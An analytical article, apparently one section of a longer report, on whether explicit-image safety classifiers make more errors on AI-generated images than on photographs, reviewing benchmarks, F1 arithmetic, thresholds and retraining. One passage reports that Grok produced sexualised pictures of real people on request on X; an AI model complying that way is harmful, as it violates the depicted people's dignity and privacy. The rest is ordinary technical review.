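Classifiers can also learn the wrong features, which is a more direct reason to expect errors. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. One network recognised cows on grass but not on a beach, because grass had been a good sign of a cow in its training pictures. Another appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had partly learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan. Some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, so its predictions were fairly good until it received scans from new hospitals.

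A classifier of explicit images could rely on similar shortcuts. If most explicit pictures in its training set came from adult websites and most acceptable ones from elsewhere, the lighting, camera angles or compression typical of those websites might raise its scores. Generated images may lack these features. Testing the classifier on more photographs of the same kind would not reveal the shortcut, because it would work on them too. High accuracy on held-out photographs is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on generated images.

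Researchers have studied texture more than any other shortcut. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. For ResNet-50, a standard network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, the figure was 22.1%.

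The team then repainted ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, leaving their shapes largely intact. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs had the right answer among its top five predictions for 92.9% of ordinary photographs, but only 16.4% of the repainted ones. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures scored 79.0% on them and 82.6% on ordinary photographs, which it had never trained on, so the weakness came mostly from the training pictures. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, reached a similar conclusion after reducing texture bias with gentler cropping and with added blur, noise and colour changes.

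More recent work disputes how much these networks rely on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the mixed pictures also had the second object's texture across the background, and that this texture often contained pieces of the object's outline. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. A basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. This evidence suggests that the network depends mainly on small local shapes.

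Both findings can be right. The smoothing left about half of the measured texture in place, and a network that works well when texture is missing might still make mistakes when texture is misleading. The texture in generated images may differ subtly from that in photographs, but neither experiment tested this.

The classifier's design probably matters too. Of the models Burgert and colleagues tested, a version of CLIP came closest to people, keeping 95% of its accuracy without texture and 76% when the pieces of the image were shuffled. LAION's detector and Stable Diffusion's filter both start from CLIP embeddings, so they might work better on unfamiliar textures than NudeNet, which does not use CLIP.

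The little evidence on this suggests the opposite. In the test where CLIP-based Q16 did badly, NudeNet's body-part detector caught 50% of nude images from its own dataset and 57% of the generated ones. The generated images had simpler content, which may have made up for any difficulty with their texture. But the result shows that training on photographs doesn't by itself determine whether recall rises or falls on generated images.

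### Are newer generators closing the gap?

If classifiers misjudge generated images because the images don't look like photographs, error rates should fall as generators get better at imitating photographs. An unchanged classifier from 2019 might do better on images made in 2026 than on images made in 2022.

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. The study used open generators released between 2022 and 2025 to make pictures of 200 kinds of animal and object. The newer the generator, the more often a classifier trained on photographs labelled its pictures correctly.

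However, when the team trained classifiers on the generated pictures and tested them on photographs, pictures from newer generators gave worse results unless the prompts were very detailed. These pictures mostly showed a few attractive, typical views of each object and left out much of the variety in real photographs. That may be why they were easy to label, since a cat in the middle of the frame is easier to recognise than one half hidden behind a sofa. A plainly explicit generated image could be easy to classify for the same reason, but one close to the policy's boundary, such as a figure in revealing clothing, might be no easier.

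The fine texture of generated images also remained unnatural. Many generators work on a compressed version of a picture and expand it at the end, which alone changes the fine detail. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through the compression of three generators and trained classifiers on the results. Accuracy on untouched photographs fell only slightly, from 73.0% to about 70%. When the classifiers could use only fine detail, accuracy fell from 51.6% to between 37% and 38%. A classifier that can also use larger shapes may therefore lose very little accuracy from unnatural texture, at least when recognising objects.

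How close generated images are to photographs also depends on the network that measures the distance. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) measured the distance from generated images to training photographs with 14 image encoders, on a scale where a fresh set of real photographs scores 1. Images from Drifting-L, a recent generator, scored 0.80 with an older encoder called Inception, which means they were closer to the training photographs than the fresh photographs were. The images scored 53 with CLIP, the encoder that several safety classifiers use, so very realistic images can still be far from photographs by CLIP's measure. This need not cause errors, because the small network that judges explicitness may ignore the features that differ.

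Results for synthetic-image detectors are similar. The best detector in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) averaged 96.1 across 33 generators, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 means every generated image ranks above every real one. For the 14 generators released after December 2024, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro, it averaged 93.4. Images from these newer generators were a little harder to tell from photographs, or at least less like the detector's training images, but the detector still distinguished them well.

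Greater photorealism helps classifiers less with pictures that aren't meant to look like photographs. When a user asks for an anime character or an oil painting, a better generator may match that style more closely. Qu and colleagues gave the same explicit pictures an increasingly strong painted style and found that classifiers trained on photographs generally did worse as the style got stronger. LAION's detector had some drawings in its training data, so it might handle certain styles better than others.

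*Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) compared human art in ten styles with imitations from successive generators, and found that each new generation's imitations were less like the human originals. Pictures from the older generators had visible flaws, while those from the newer ones often looked like photographs or 3D renders even when the request was for a painting. Some requests for stylised images may therefore produce pictures that are easier for a classifier trained on photographs to judge correctly.

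A platform for photorealistic images and one for digital art could thus see opposite trends with the same classifier. If a test pools both kinds of image, its average may not apply to either platform, and the average will change with the mix of styles the testers happened to collect.

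## How much worse classifiers do on generated images in tests

The third premise, that classifiers make more errors on generated images, can be tested directly. Qu and colleagues ran the fullest published test, using eight classifiers on two sets of images that the same people had labelled. Later tests cover newer generators and commercial moderation tools but don't include photographs for comparison.

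### Scores on real and generated images

The real images in *UnsafeBench* came from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned images from the web. The generated ones came from Lexica, an online gallery of AI-made pictures. The researchers searched both with the same 158 keywords, based on 11 kinds of content that OpenAI restricted on its DALL·E generator. Two of them labelled each image as safe, unsafe or impossible to judge, and a third labelled the images the first two disagreed on. The researchers then sorted the unsafe images by category. After dropping the images they could not judge, they had 10,146 safe and unsafe images.

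Their agreement was only moderate (0.47), but it was about the same for real images (0.49) as for generated ones (0.46), so doubtful labels probably don't explain a gap in classifier performance between the two.

The sexual category contains 510 real and 544 generated images, and seven of the eight classifiers cover it. SD_Filter is Stable Diffusion's built-in filter, and NSFW_Detector is LAION's detector. GPT-4V, InstructBLIP and LLaVA are general-purpose vision-language models.

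| Classifier | F1, real images | F1, generated images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD_Filter | 0.833 | 0.727 | −0.106 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 | −0.105 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 | −0.054 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 | −0.039 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 | −0.039 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 | +0.123 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 | +0.192 |
| Flagging every image (calculated) | 0.817 | 0.757 | −0.060 |

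Five classifiers did worse on generated images and two did better, but these scores need careful interpretation. Most of the images in this category are explicit, so a classifier that flagged everything (last row) would beat five of the seven on real images. It would also score 0.06 lower on generated images than on real ones, even though it treated both the same way.

The vision-language models' scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. The researchers gave each model three versions and used the majority answer. Across all categories, GPT-4V's F1 was 0.61 when the prompt only asked whether the image was safe, and 0.68 and 0.71 for the two prompts that included the rules. These differences are much larger than the one between its overall scores on real images (0.712) and generated images (0.707). The researchers also counted a refusal to answer as "unsafe", so GPT-4V may have received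 credit for some images that it declined to judge.

### How much the mix of images explains

About 69% of the real images in the sexual category are explicit, compared with 61% of the generated ones. If r is a classifier's recall, f is its false positive rate and k is the number of acceptable images for every explicit one, then

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f × k)

Here k is 0.45 for the real images and 0.64 for the generated ones, so a classifier with the same recall and false positive rate on both sets will have a lower F1 on the generated images, unless it never flags an acceptable image.

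This could account for all of GPT-4V's decline. With a recall of 94.5% and a false positive rate of 53% on both sets, it would score 0.866 and 0.827, exactly as reported. Such a high false positive rate is plausible because the acceptable images came from the same keyword searches as the explicit ones, so many are probably borderline. GPT-4V also wrongly flagged 42.5% of acceptable images in the hate category. InstructBLIP would get its two reported scores with a recall of 82% and a false positive rate of 55% on both sets. Neither model's decline is good evidence that it made more errors on generated images.

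The two largest declines, for SD_Filter and NSFW_Detector, almost certainly reflect higher error rates on the generated images in this test, not just the new mix. If both classifiers did at least as well as chance and their error rates didn't change, the new mix could lower SD_Filter's score to 0.777 at worst, but it scored 0.727. NSFW_Detector's score could fall to 0.728 at worst, but it scored 0.678. Even these lower limits are extreme cases. With a false positive rate of 20%, the mix would lower SD_Filter's score by less than 0.02.

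NudeNet's result is harder to interpret because the mix could lower its score to 0.611, close to its actual 0.596. With this many images, chance alone could also produce a difference of about 0.07 between its two scores.

The mix of safe and unsafe images can also make a classifier look better on generated images. In the category for shocking images, 27% of the real images and 72% of the generated ones are unsafe. The F1 score of Q16, the harmful-image classifier trained on photographs, rises from 0.630 on the real images to 0.836 on the generated ones, but flagging every generated image would give 0.835.

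The F1 scores also don't show which kind of error increased. If SD_Filter had a false positive rate of 20% on both sets, its scores would mean that recall fell from about 78% to 64%, so it missed more explicit images. But the scores would be the same if recall stayed at 78% and the false positive rate rose from 20% to 56%, so that the filter blocked far more acceptable images. Qu and colleagues show examples of both kinds of error but don't give separate rates for the sexual category.

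### Does training on photographs explain the pattern?

The best evidence that training data matters comes from comparing NSFW_Detector with MultiHeaded. Both put a small network on top of a fixed CLIP encoder. NSFW_Detector was trained mostly on web photographs and scored 0.105 lower on generated images, while MultiHeaded was trained only on generated images and scored 0.123 higher on them. These results are consistent with each classifier doing best on the kind of image it was trained on, which is how Qu and colleagues explain MultiHeaded's result.

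Another possible explanation is that MultiHeaded learned what Stable Diffusion's pictures look like, or its labellers' own standards, rather than something that applies to generated images in general. Many of its training images came from Stable Diffusion, as most of Lexica's do. Some of the same researchers also built MultiHeaded and labelled its training images. A test on pictures from an unrelated generator, labelled by other people, could separate these possibilities.

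LLaVA's result is harder to explain, because it improved the most on generated images and there is no sign that it was trained on them. Its developers trained it on captioned web images and on written instructions produced by another AI model. Qu and colleagues say only that, in general, classifiers' scores depend on how their training images differ from the test images. LLaVA may have been less likely to label pictures of real people unsafe, or the explicit pictures on Lexica may have been more obviously explicit. Separate figures for recall and false positives would help to choose between these explanations. LLaVA's result does show that a model can do better on generated images without any known training on them.

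SD_Filter doesn't fit the simple explanation either, because it had the largest decline even though its makers built it for generated images and never trained it on labelled photographs. SD_Filter, NSFW_Detector, MultiHeaded and LLaVA share a CLIP encoder design, yet two of the four got worse on generated images and two got better. Differences in the components added on top of the encoder probably matter more here than the encoder's training on photographs.

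### Painted styles and grids

To find the cause of the errors, Qu and colleagues grouped the images that SD_Filter, NSFW_Detector and NudeNet had misjudged. Nudity in an artistic style and grids of four or nine small pictures stood out among the explicit generated images that the classifiers missed. Among the real images, the classifiers rarely missed realistic nudity.

The researchers then ran an experiment that changed only the presentation of images. They started with 20 sexual and 20 violent images from LAION-5B, all realistic and correctly flagged by the relevant classifiers. They used Stable Diffusion to make six versions of each in the style of an oil painting, from very slightly to strongly altered. They also made 2×2, 3×3 and 4×4 grids of smaller images. That gave 360 versions, but after the researchers removed those in which the editing had changed the content, 17 originals and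 153 versions were left.

NSFW_Detector and NudeNet classified the sexual images, and Q16 classified the violent ones. All three generally made more mistakes when the painted style was stronger and when the grids had more pictures. This test is better evidence about style than the comparison of Lexica with LAION-5B, because it uses the same scenes throughout.

However, the experiment was very small. The 17 originals include both sexual and violent images, so if the split was roughly even, one sexual image changes the result for sexual images by more than ten percentage points. The classifiers had also judged all the originals correctly, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. Some of that fall might have occurred with any change to the images. As a control, Stable Diffusion could have redrawn the same images in a photographic style, to show how much of the fall came from the painted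 style and how much from the redrawing.

The poor results on grids may have little to do with AI. NSFW_Detector shrinks every image to 224 pixels across, so each picture in a four-by-four grid is 56 pixels wide when the classifier processes it. A collage of ordinary photographs would have the same problem. A platform could receive many collages, but a company that checks its own generator's pictures one at a time wouldn't.

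Fine noise is a less likely cause. Generated images in the study were noisier than real ones. But when the researchers added very faint random noise to correctly classified images, the five classifiers that are not vision-language models changed their output on at most 0.1% of them. Stronger noise might have more effect.

### Other differences between the two sets

The images in LAION-5B and Lexica differ in more than whether AI generated them. Lexica is a gallery of pictures that people chose to share, many in the style of paintings or digital art, while LAION-5B contains all kinds of images from the web. A lower score on Lexica could therefore come from artistic style, AI generation or both. The study has no set of paintings and drawings made by people to compare with the generated images. If the classifiers missed nudity in those just as often, the right conclusion would be that they do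 poorly on art, whether or not AI made it.

The real images may include drawings as well as photographs, because the researchers searched LAION-5B for them and gave cartoon or animated nudity as one example of sexual content. If these classifiers do worse on drawings than on photographs, the measured gap between photographs and generated images would be too small.

NSFW_Detector had an advantage on the real images because it was trained on an earlier LAION dataset, also collected from the web. Part of its decline may be the usual drop in performance when a classifier is tested on data unlike its training data. Photographs from another source could cause a similar decline, just as Q16's recall differed between two sets of real images.

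The researchers also discarded 29% of Lexica's generated images as impossible to label, often because they were blurry or contained unreadable text, compared with 13% of LAION-5B's images. A moderation system in use has to score such images, but the test doesn't measure how well it would do on them.

Finally, although Qu and colleagues presented the study at a conference in October 2025, the classifiers they tested are old for this field. All date from 2023 or before, including an early preview of GPT-4V, and the two with the clearest declines, SD_Filter and NSFW_Detector, date from 2022. Qu and colleagues also acknowledge that nearly all the generated images came from Stable Diffusion. The test is evidence about those two classifiers and the pictures on Lexica a few years ago, so a company with a newer classifier or a different generator can't assume the same loss of 0.1.

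### Commercial tools on newer generators

Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested tools that companies use today on images from five open generators: Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-dev and two community-made variants, AbsoluteReality and Juggernaut-XL. Eight people rated a sample of 1,500 images for several kinds of harm, with at least four ratings per image. They rated sexual content as absent, mild, moderate or extreme. Their agreement on sexual content was 0.85, compared with 0.47 in *UnsafeBench*, though the *UnsafeBench* figure covers all kinds of unsafe content.

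The team gave the images to OpenAI's Moderation API, Amazon Rekognition and Google's *ShieldGemma 2*. In the main analysis, even mild sexual content counted as a violation. The last column shows how often each tool gave a sexual image a higher score than an acceptable one.

| Tool | Precision | Recall | Recall if mild content is acceptable | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 98.2% | 30.4% | 44.4% | 92% |
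| Amazon Rekognition | 64.7% | 70.7% | 81.5% | 83% |
| *ShieldGemma 2* | 10.0% | 20.1% | 21.0% | 50% |

For sexual content, only OpenAI's tool had high precision but low recall, although the study describes current moderation systems in general that way. Rekognition caught more than twice as many of the sexual images as OpenAI's tool did, but it also raised more false alarms. ShieldGemma 2 did badly on both precision and recall.

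The low recall of OpenAI's tool depends heavily on what counts as a violation. Going by the published percentages, about 184 of the 1,500 images had some sexual content, and the tool flagged 56 of them. About 60 of the 184 had only mild content, which could mean a suggestive pose or revealing clothing without nudity, and the tool flagged one of these. Many policies would allow such images, so not flagging them isn't necessarily an error. Of the roughly 124 images with moderate or extreme content, the tool flagged 55, so it still missed more than half at the team's threshold of 0.5.

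The threshold is also part of the problem. OpenAI's tool ranked 92% of pairs correctly, better than Rekognition, so its scores contained a lot of information that was lost when the threshold was applied. It wrongly flagged only about one acceptable image in 1,300, so a company that lowered the threshold would probably catch many more sexual images before false alarms became a serious problem. The study doesn't report results at other thresholds for this purpose.

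In this test, *ShieldGemma 2* caught 20.1% of the images it should have flagged and wrongly flagged about 25% of acceptable ones. That is hard to reconcile with Google's own test, in which it caught 89.7% of generated images that broke the sexual-content policy. Different images and definitions could explain some of the gap, but ranking pairs no better than chance is surprisingly poor for a model that Google trained partly on generated images. The set-up may also have differed in a way that matters, such as in the wording of the policy the model received. Until another team repeats the test, neither result is a reliable guide to how the model would do elsewhere.

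### Low recall is not the same as a drop

None of these figures shows that the tools do worse on generated images, because Giakoumoglou and colleagues did not run the tools on matching photographs. OpenAI's tool, for example, would show no drop if it also caught 30% of photographs with a similar mix of mild and explicit content, but a drop of 50 percentage points if it caught 80%. The researchers suggest that the tools probably learned mainly from photographs and that this probably contributes to the tools' errors, but they did not test either idea.

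A comparison between the generators gives some reason for doubt. If a tool failed because generated images don't look like photographs, it should do worst on the least realistic ones. The raters found about three quarters of AbsoluteReality's pictures unrealistic, whereas FLUX.1-dev produced the largest share of realistic ones. Yet the results seem to go the other way:

| Generator | Images from sexual prompts that people rated as sexual | Images from sexual prompts that OpenAI's tool flagged |
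|---|---|---|
| AbsoluteReality | 54% | 45.8% |
| Juggernaut-XL | 50% | 32.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 32% | 10.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 36% | 10.4% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 66% | 10.4% |

People rated only 50 images per generator, while the tool's figures cover a much larger set, so dividing one column by the other gives only a rough estimate of recall. Still, the gap between AbsoluteReality and FLUX.1-dev is too large to be due to sampling chance. The most likely reason is that the images differed in how explicit they were. The makers of AbsoluteReality and Juggernaut-XL market them as able to produce adult content, so their images may have included more full nudity, while more of FLUX.1-dev's may have been merely suggestive. A single recall figure for all generated images would hide most of this variation.

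Tests also need people to label what each picture shows, because a sexual prompt doesn't always produce a sexual picture. Only 47.6% of the images from sexual prompts in this study had any sexual content. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) found that some generators often produced garbled pictures in response to complicated requests. In one test with 50 unsafe prompts, 80% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were garbled. The garbled pictures showed nothing recognisable, so OpenAI's Moderation API was right to classify 99.4% of those from all the generators as safe. A test that labelled pictures by their prompts would have counted these correct classifications as misses.

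### More false alarms on realistic skin

A classifier can also go wrong on generated images by flagging too many of them. *TEA* (2026), a paper on making generators forget concepts such as nudity, used NudeNet's body-part detector to count how often nudity still appeared. It also ran LlavaGuard, a safety classifier based on a vision-language model, on the same pictures from FLUX.1-dev. On three standard sets of prompts, NudeNet flagged 67.9%, 72.2% and 58.7% of the unmodified generator's pictures, while LlavaGuard found sexual content or nudity in 11.5%, 46.8% and 20.7%.

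The disagreement alone doesn't show which classifier was wrong, and LlavaGuard may have missed some nudity. But the team looked at pictures from the altered generator that NudeNet had flagged, and the people in the examples it shows are clothed. NudeNet had flagged bare shoulders, midriffs and upper chests. The team suggests that FLUX.1-dev's pictures may trigger NudeNet more easily than those from older versions of Stable Diffusion because they have higher resolution and more realistic skin.

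If that is right, more realistic images can make a tool trained on photographs less accurate, so errors may not fade as generators improve. But NudeNet might flag bare shoulders in photographs just as often. The test included no photographs, so it shows a high rate of false alarms on one newer generator's images but doesn't show that AI generation caused them.

### Synthetic-image detectors on explicit images

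Giakoumoglou and colleagues also tested synthetic-image detectors, which score how likely an image is to be AI-made. The first four they tested had been trained on images without explicit content, and all four gave extremely harmful images lower scores than they gave safe ones. SPAI's average score fell from 87.6% on safe images to 79.9% on extremely harmful ones, and DeFake's from 77.9% to 67.0%.

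Three of the detectors had versions trained further on images from social media, some of them explicit, and these versions showed the opposite pattern. SPAI's average score rose from 81.4% on safe images to 97.3% on extreme ones. The team concludes that training data for detectors should include explicit images. That seems sensible, but the test has two weaknesses.

First, "extreme" covers every kind of harm in the study. The human ratings imply about 174 images with extreme violence and only 17 with extreme sexual content, so the averages mostly reflect violent images and are weak evidence about nudity.

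The other weakness is that every picture in this part of the test was AI-made. A detector could rate them all correctly by treating explicit content as a sign of AI, but it would then wrongly flag explicit photographs as AI-made. The retrained version of SPAI may be doing something like this, since it was less confident than the original about safe AI-made images and much more confident about harmful ones. Testing it on explicit photographs would have shown whether it had become better at detecting AI-made images or had replaced one shortcut with another.

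### Few tests of current systems

Few published tests measure how current safety classifiers perform on images from current generators, and none of those described here includes comparable photographs. Google's figures for *ShieldGemma 2* and OpenAI's for its ChatGPT Images 2.0 monitor both come from generated images alone. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) describes a newer classifier from the image company Freepik, trained on 100,000 images with AI-made labels, as more accurate than other public classifiers, especially on generated images. The paper gives no figures to support this and uses the classifier only as a tool for another purpose.

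Leng and colleagues compared three classifiers with human labels on 400 generated images. OpenAI's Moderation API matched the human labels on 89.2% of them, MultiHeaded on 73.5% and Stable Diffusion's filter on 59.0%. The filter scored low partly because it is designed to detect only sexual images, while the test also included violent, disturbing, hateful and political ones.

The 89.2% and the 30.4% recall that Giakoumoglou and colleagues found for OpenAI's tool measure different things. Only about one in eight images in their study was sexual, so the tool classified about 91% of all the images correctly while missing most of the sexual ones.

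*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* provides the most realistic test of a recent model. It used the vision-language model Qwen3.5 to find sexualised pictures of real people that Grok had made on X in early 2026. In a check of 200 conversations, the model's recall was about 98% both for detecting requests for such pictures and for detecting that Grok had complied. Its precision was lower, as a human reviewer confirmed only 1,526 of the 2,643 conversations it flagged, or 58%.

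That recall figure may be too high, because half of the 200 conversations in the check were ones that Qwen3.5 had flagged, although it had flagged only about 5% of the whole collection. The published figures are consistent with one missed case among the 100 unflagged conversations in the check. At that rate, there would be about 474 missed cases among all 47,398 unflagged conversations, and the true recall would be about 76%. One case is too few for a good estimate, and the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from under 40% to 99%. Qwen3.5 also had the users' requests and, in many cases, the original photographs, so a classifier that receives only the finished picture would have a harder task.

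## Changing the threshold, retraining, or building a new detector

If a company finds in testing that its classifier makes more errors on generated images than on photographs, it can move the threshold, retrain the classifier's final layer or fine-tune the whole model. The fourth premise is that these simpler repairs would not be enough. If none of them works, the company can build a new detector or give a general vision-language model a written policy.

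### Moving the threshold

Moving the threshold requires no training, but the company needs labelled images from the generators it is concerned about. It runs its classifier on these images, calculates recall and the false positive rate at each possible threshold, and chooses the balance of errors it prefers. The sample needs plenty of explicit images, because even if the classifier catches 180 out of 200, its true recall could be anywhere from about 85% to 93%.

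Some classifiers let a platform choose which levels of sexual content to block, as well as where to set the threshold. Freepik's detector gives each image four probabilities, for neutral, low, medium and high levels of sexual content, which add up to 1. According to Prodia's *Classifying Images*, a guide from a company that hosts the detector, Freepik recommends adding up the probabilities of every level the platform wants to block and comparing the total with a threshold, typically 0.5. Suppose an image scores 0.35 for neutral, 0.25 for low, 0.25 for medium and 0.15 for high. At a threshold of 0.5, a platform that blocks medium and high would allow the image, because the total is 0.40, but a children's service that blocks everything above neutral would flag it, because the total is 0.65.

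Lowering the threshold can fix the problem if a classifier scores AI-generated images lower overall but still scores the sexual ones above the acceptable ones. It can't fix a classifier that no longer separates the two, and lowering it for every upload also flags more acceptable photographs. A lower threshold may work for OpenAI's Moderation API, which missed most sexual images in the test by Giakoumoglou and colleagues but still usually scored them higher than acceptable ones.

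### Retraining the final layer

If the scores overlap too much, the next easiest option is to retrain the part of the classifier that turns an embedding into a score. With a CLIP-based classifier, the company runs each labelled image through CLIP once, stores the embedding and trains a new final layer on the stored embeddings. This takes little computation, so most of the work is labelling. MultiHeaded's developers used 800 images, and Qu and colleagues used about 8,100 for the retraining experiment described below. At ten seconds a label, one person would need about 22 hours to label 8,100 images once.

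This fixes errors caused by the old layer using the embedding badly. It can't help if CLIP gives nearly the same embedding to two images that need different labels, or if shrinking the picture has removed the detail that matters. It is also less promising for NudeNet, because its earlier layers learned only from NudeNet's own image collection.

The main risk is that the classifier will do worse on photographs. MultiHeaded, which was trained only on generated images, had a lower F1 on real ones. Training on both kinds should reduce this risk if each kind includes both explicit and acceptable images. If all the explicit examples were generated and all the acceptable ones were photographs, the new layer could separate them perfectly by detecting which images were AI-generated, without learning anything about nudity.

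Retraining can bring large improvements. *Towards Safe Synthetic Image Generation On the Web* (Muneer and Woo, 2025) compared the original Q16, a CLIP-based classifier of harmful images, with a fine-tuned version. Precision rose from 49.1% to 77.7%, recall from 73.0% to 83.2%, and F1 from 59.3% to 80.0%. Changing a threshold usually improves either precision or recall and worsens the other, so the improvement in both suggests that Q16 became better at separating harmful images from harmless ones. The test covered several kinds of harm, and the paper doesn't report a separate result for sexual content.

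### Fine-tuning the whole model

Fine-tuning changes the inside of a model as well as its last layer. For a vision-language model with billions of weights, adjusting all of them takes a lot of memory and computation. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this by leaving the original weights alone and learning a small correction to them:

W′ = W + BA

Here W is one of the model's grids of weights, and B and A are much thinner grids whose product, the correction, has the same shape as W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so training adjusts only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. A low rank limits how complicated the correction can be. The company can remove the correction to get the original model back.

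Qu and colleagues built PerspectiveVision by fine-tuning LLaVA, the open vision-language model in their earlier comparison, with LoRA. They trained it on 80% of *UnsafeBench* and kept 20% for testing. Each training example contained an image, a prompt listing banned categories, and the correct answer. They shuffled the categories and randomly left out some that didn't apply to the image. For some unsafe images, they listed only categories that the image did not violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". They did this to teach the model to apply the list it was given.

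They compared PerspectiveVision with two cheaper methods that keep CLIP fixed. One trains a simple layer for each category. The other, prompt learning, adjusts the text embeddings with which CLIP compares an image. They also tested GPT-4V without any extra training. The scores are F1:

| Test images | Simple layer on CLIP | Prompt learning on CLIP | PerspectiveVision | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
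| *UnsafeBench* test split | 0.859 | 0.687 | 0.844 | 0.717 |
| SMID (moral and immoral scenes) | 0.365 | 0.623 | 0.557 | 0.532 |
| MultiHeaded's data (generated) | 0.654 | 0.500 | 0.675 | 0.577 |
| NudeNet's data | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.991 |
| Self-harm | 0.801 | 0.971 | 0.948 | 0.924 |
| Violent behaviour | 0.740 | 0.931 | 0.908 | 0.921 |
| Published average, five outside sets | 0.752 | 0.802 | 0.836 | 0.830 |
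| Plain mean, five outside sets (calculated) | 0.703 | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.789 |

Three of the published averages are higher than the plain mean of the five scores, for no obvious reason. PerspectiveVision ranks first on both measures, but prompt learning moves ahead of GPT-4V on the plain mean.

On the test split, the simple layer did slightly better than PerspectiveVision, so retraining a small classifier was enough when the new images came from the same sources and the same people labelled them. The simple layer did much worse on the outside datasets, but this seems to be limited evidence that detecting sexual images needs a larger model, because the averages cover many other kinds of content. About nine-tenths of the difference between the two plain averages comes from the SMID, self-harm and violence datasets.

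The other two datasets are more relevant here. On NudeNet's data, the simple layer scored 0.954 and PerspectiveVision 0.986. On MultiHeaded's 800 generated images, they scored 0.654 and 0.675, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both did better on these images than GPT-4V, a far more capable model that had no training on *UnsafeBench*. In this test, training on generated examples seems to have mattered more than model size.

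That evidence is limited because MultiHeaded's images cover several kinds of harm, and some of the same researchers labelled both that dataset and *UnsafeBench*. The comparison also doesn't include a version of PerspectiveVision trained only on real images, which would have shown how much the generated images contributed.

The experiment supports retraining more than building a new detector. LLaVA had an F1 of 0.549 on all of *UnsafeBench* before fine-tuning, and PerspectiveVision scored 0.844 on the test split. For a company that already uses LLaVA, this is retraining, but one that uses NudeNet would have to switch to a much larger and slower model.

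Fine-tuning can also damage abilities the model already had. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) aims to reduce CLIP's association with explicit content while preserving what it learned in its original training. PerspectiveVision's score on NudeNet's data suggests that it still recognised nudity in photographs, probably because its training included real images. But a high F1 on that dataset gives little indication of how often it would wrongly flag beach or medical photographs, so a company would need to test those separately.

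### Building a new detector

A company that builds a new detector can choose the training images, the labels and the design, but it has to collect many more examples. Freepik's detector is a small one of this kind, with 86.4 million parameters according to the company, which last updated it in May 2025.

Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026), in *KidsNanny*, tested it on the 1,054 images in the sexual category of *UnsafeBench*. They work for the company that makes KidsNanny, a competing product, so their results for KidsNanny need independent confirmation. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

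| Classifier | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falconsai | 91.2% | 40.7% | 7% | 56.3% |
| NudeNet | 74.0% | 78.2% | 51% | 76.0% |
| Freepik | 86.8% | 76.1% | 21% | 81.1% |
| *ShieldGemma 2* | 65.0% | 93.6% | 93% | 76.7% |
| LlavaGuard | 86.2% | 83.0% | 25% | 84.6% |
| KidsNanny, full system | 83.2% | 89.3% | 33% | 86.2% |
| Flagging every image (calculated) | 64.8% | 100% | 100% | 78.6% |

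Freepik's detector had a real advantage over NudeNet, with nearly the same recall and less than half the false positive rate. Its lead over other old classifiers is less certain. When Qu and colleagues tested the same images, Stable Diffusion's filter had an F1 of 78.5% and LAION's detector 73.8%. But NudeNet's F1 was 62.4% in their test and 76.0% in this one, perhaps because the two teams used different versions or settings. That 13.6-point difference is much larger than Freepik's 2.6-point lead over Stable Diffusion's filter.

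These results also don't test the claim in *Bias at the End of the Score* that Freepik's detector is especially accurate on generated images, because Panchal and colleagues combined generated and real images. They could have reported the two separately, since *UnsafeBench* records where each image came from.

*ShieldGemma 2* flagged about 93% of the acceptable images, so its high recall is of little value. It has now barely distinguished sexual images from acceptable ones in two independent tests. A company that replaced an old classifier with *ShieldGemma 2* just because it was newer could end up worse off.

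A much larger training set doesn't guarantee a good detector either. Muneer and Woo assembled a million prompt-image pairs. The 500,000 unsafe pairs consist of 480,000 with images from two fast versions of Stable Diffusion XL and 20,000 altered examples. The safe half contains 400,000 generated images and 100,000 ordinary photographs. Their detector uses CLIP to turn the prompt and the image into embeddings, then learns how the two relate. It reached 92.3% accuracy, 92.9% recall and an F1 of 88.0%, compared with an F1 of 80.0% for the fine-tuned Q16. Fine-tuning Q16 achieved about 70% of the improvement in F1 that came from switching to the new detector.

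The dataset has two weaknesses for training a detector to find sexual images on a platform. All its photographs are safe, so a detector trained on it could learn that photographs are never explicit. The paper also doesn't describe anyone checking what the generated pictures showed. Sexual prompts often produce pictures without sexual content, so many harmless pictures may be labeled "unsafe".

### Checks that only the generator's operator can run

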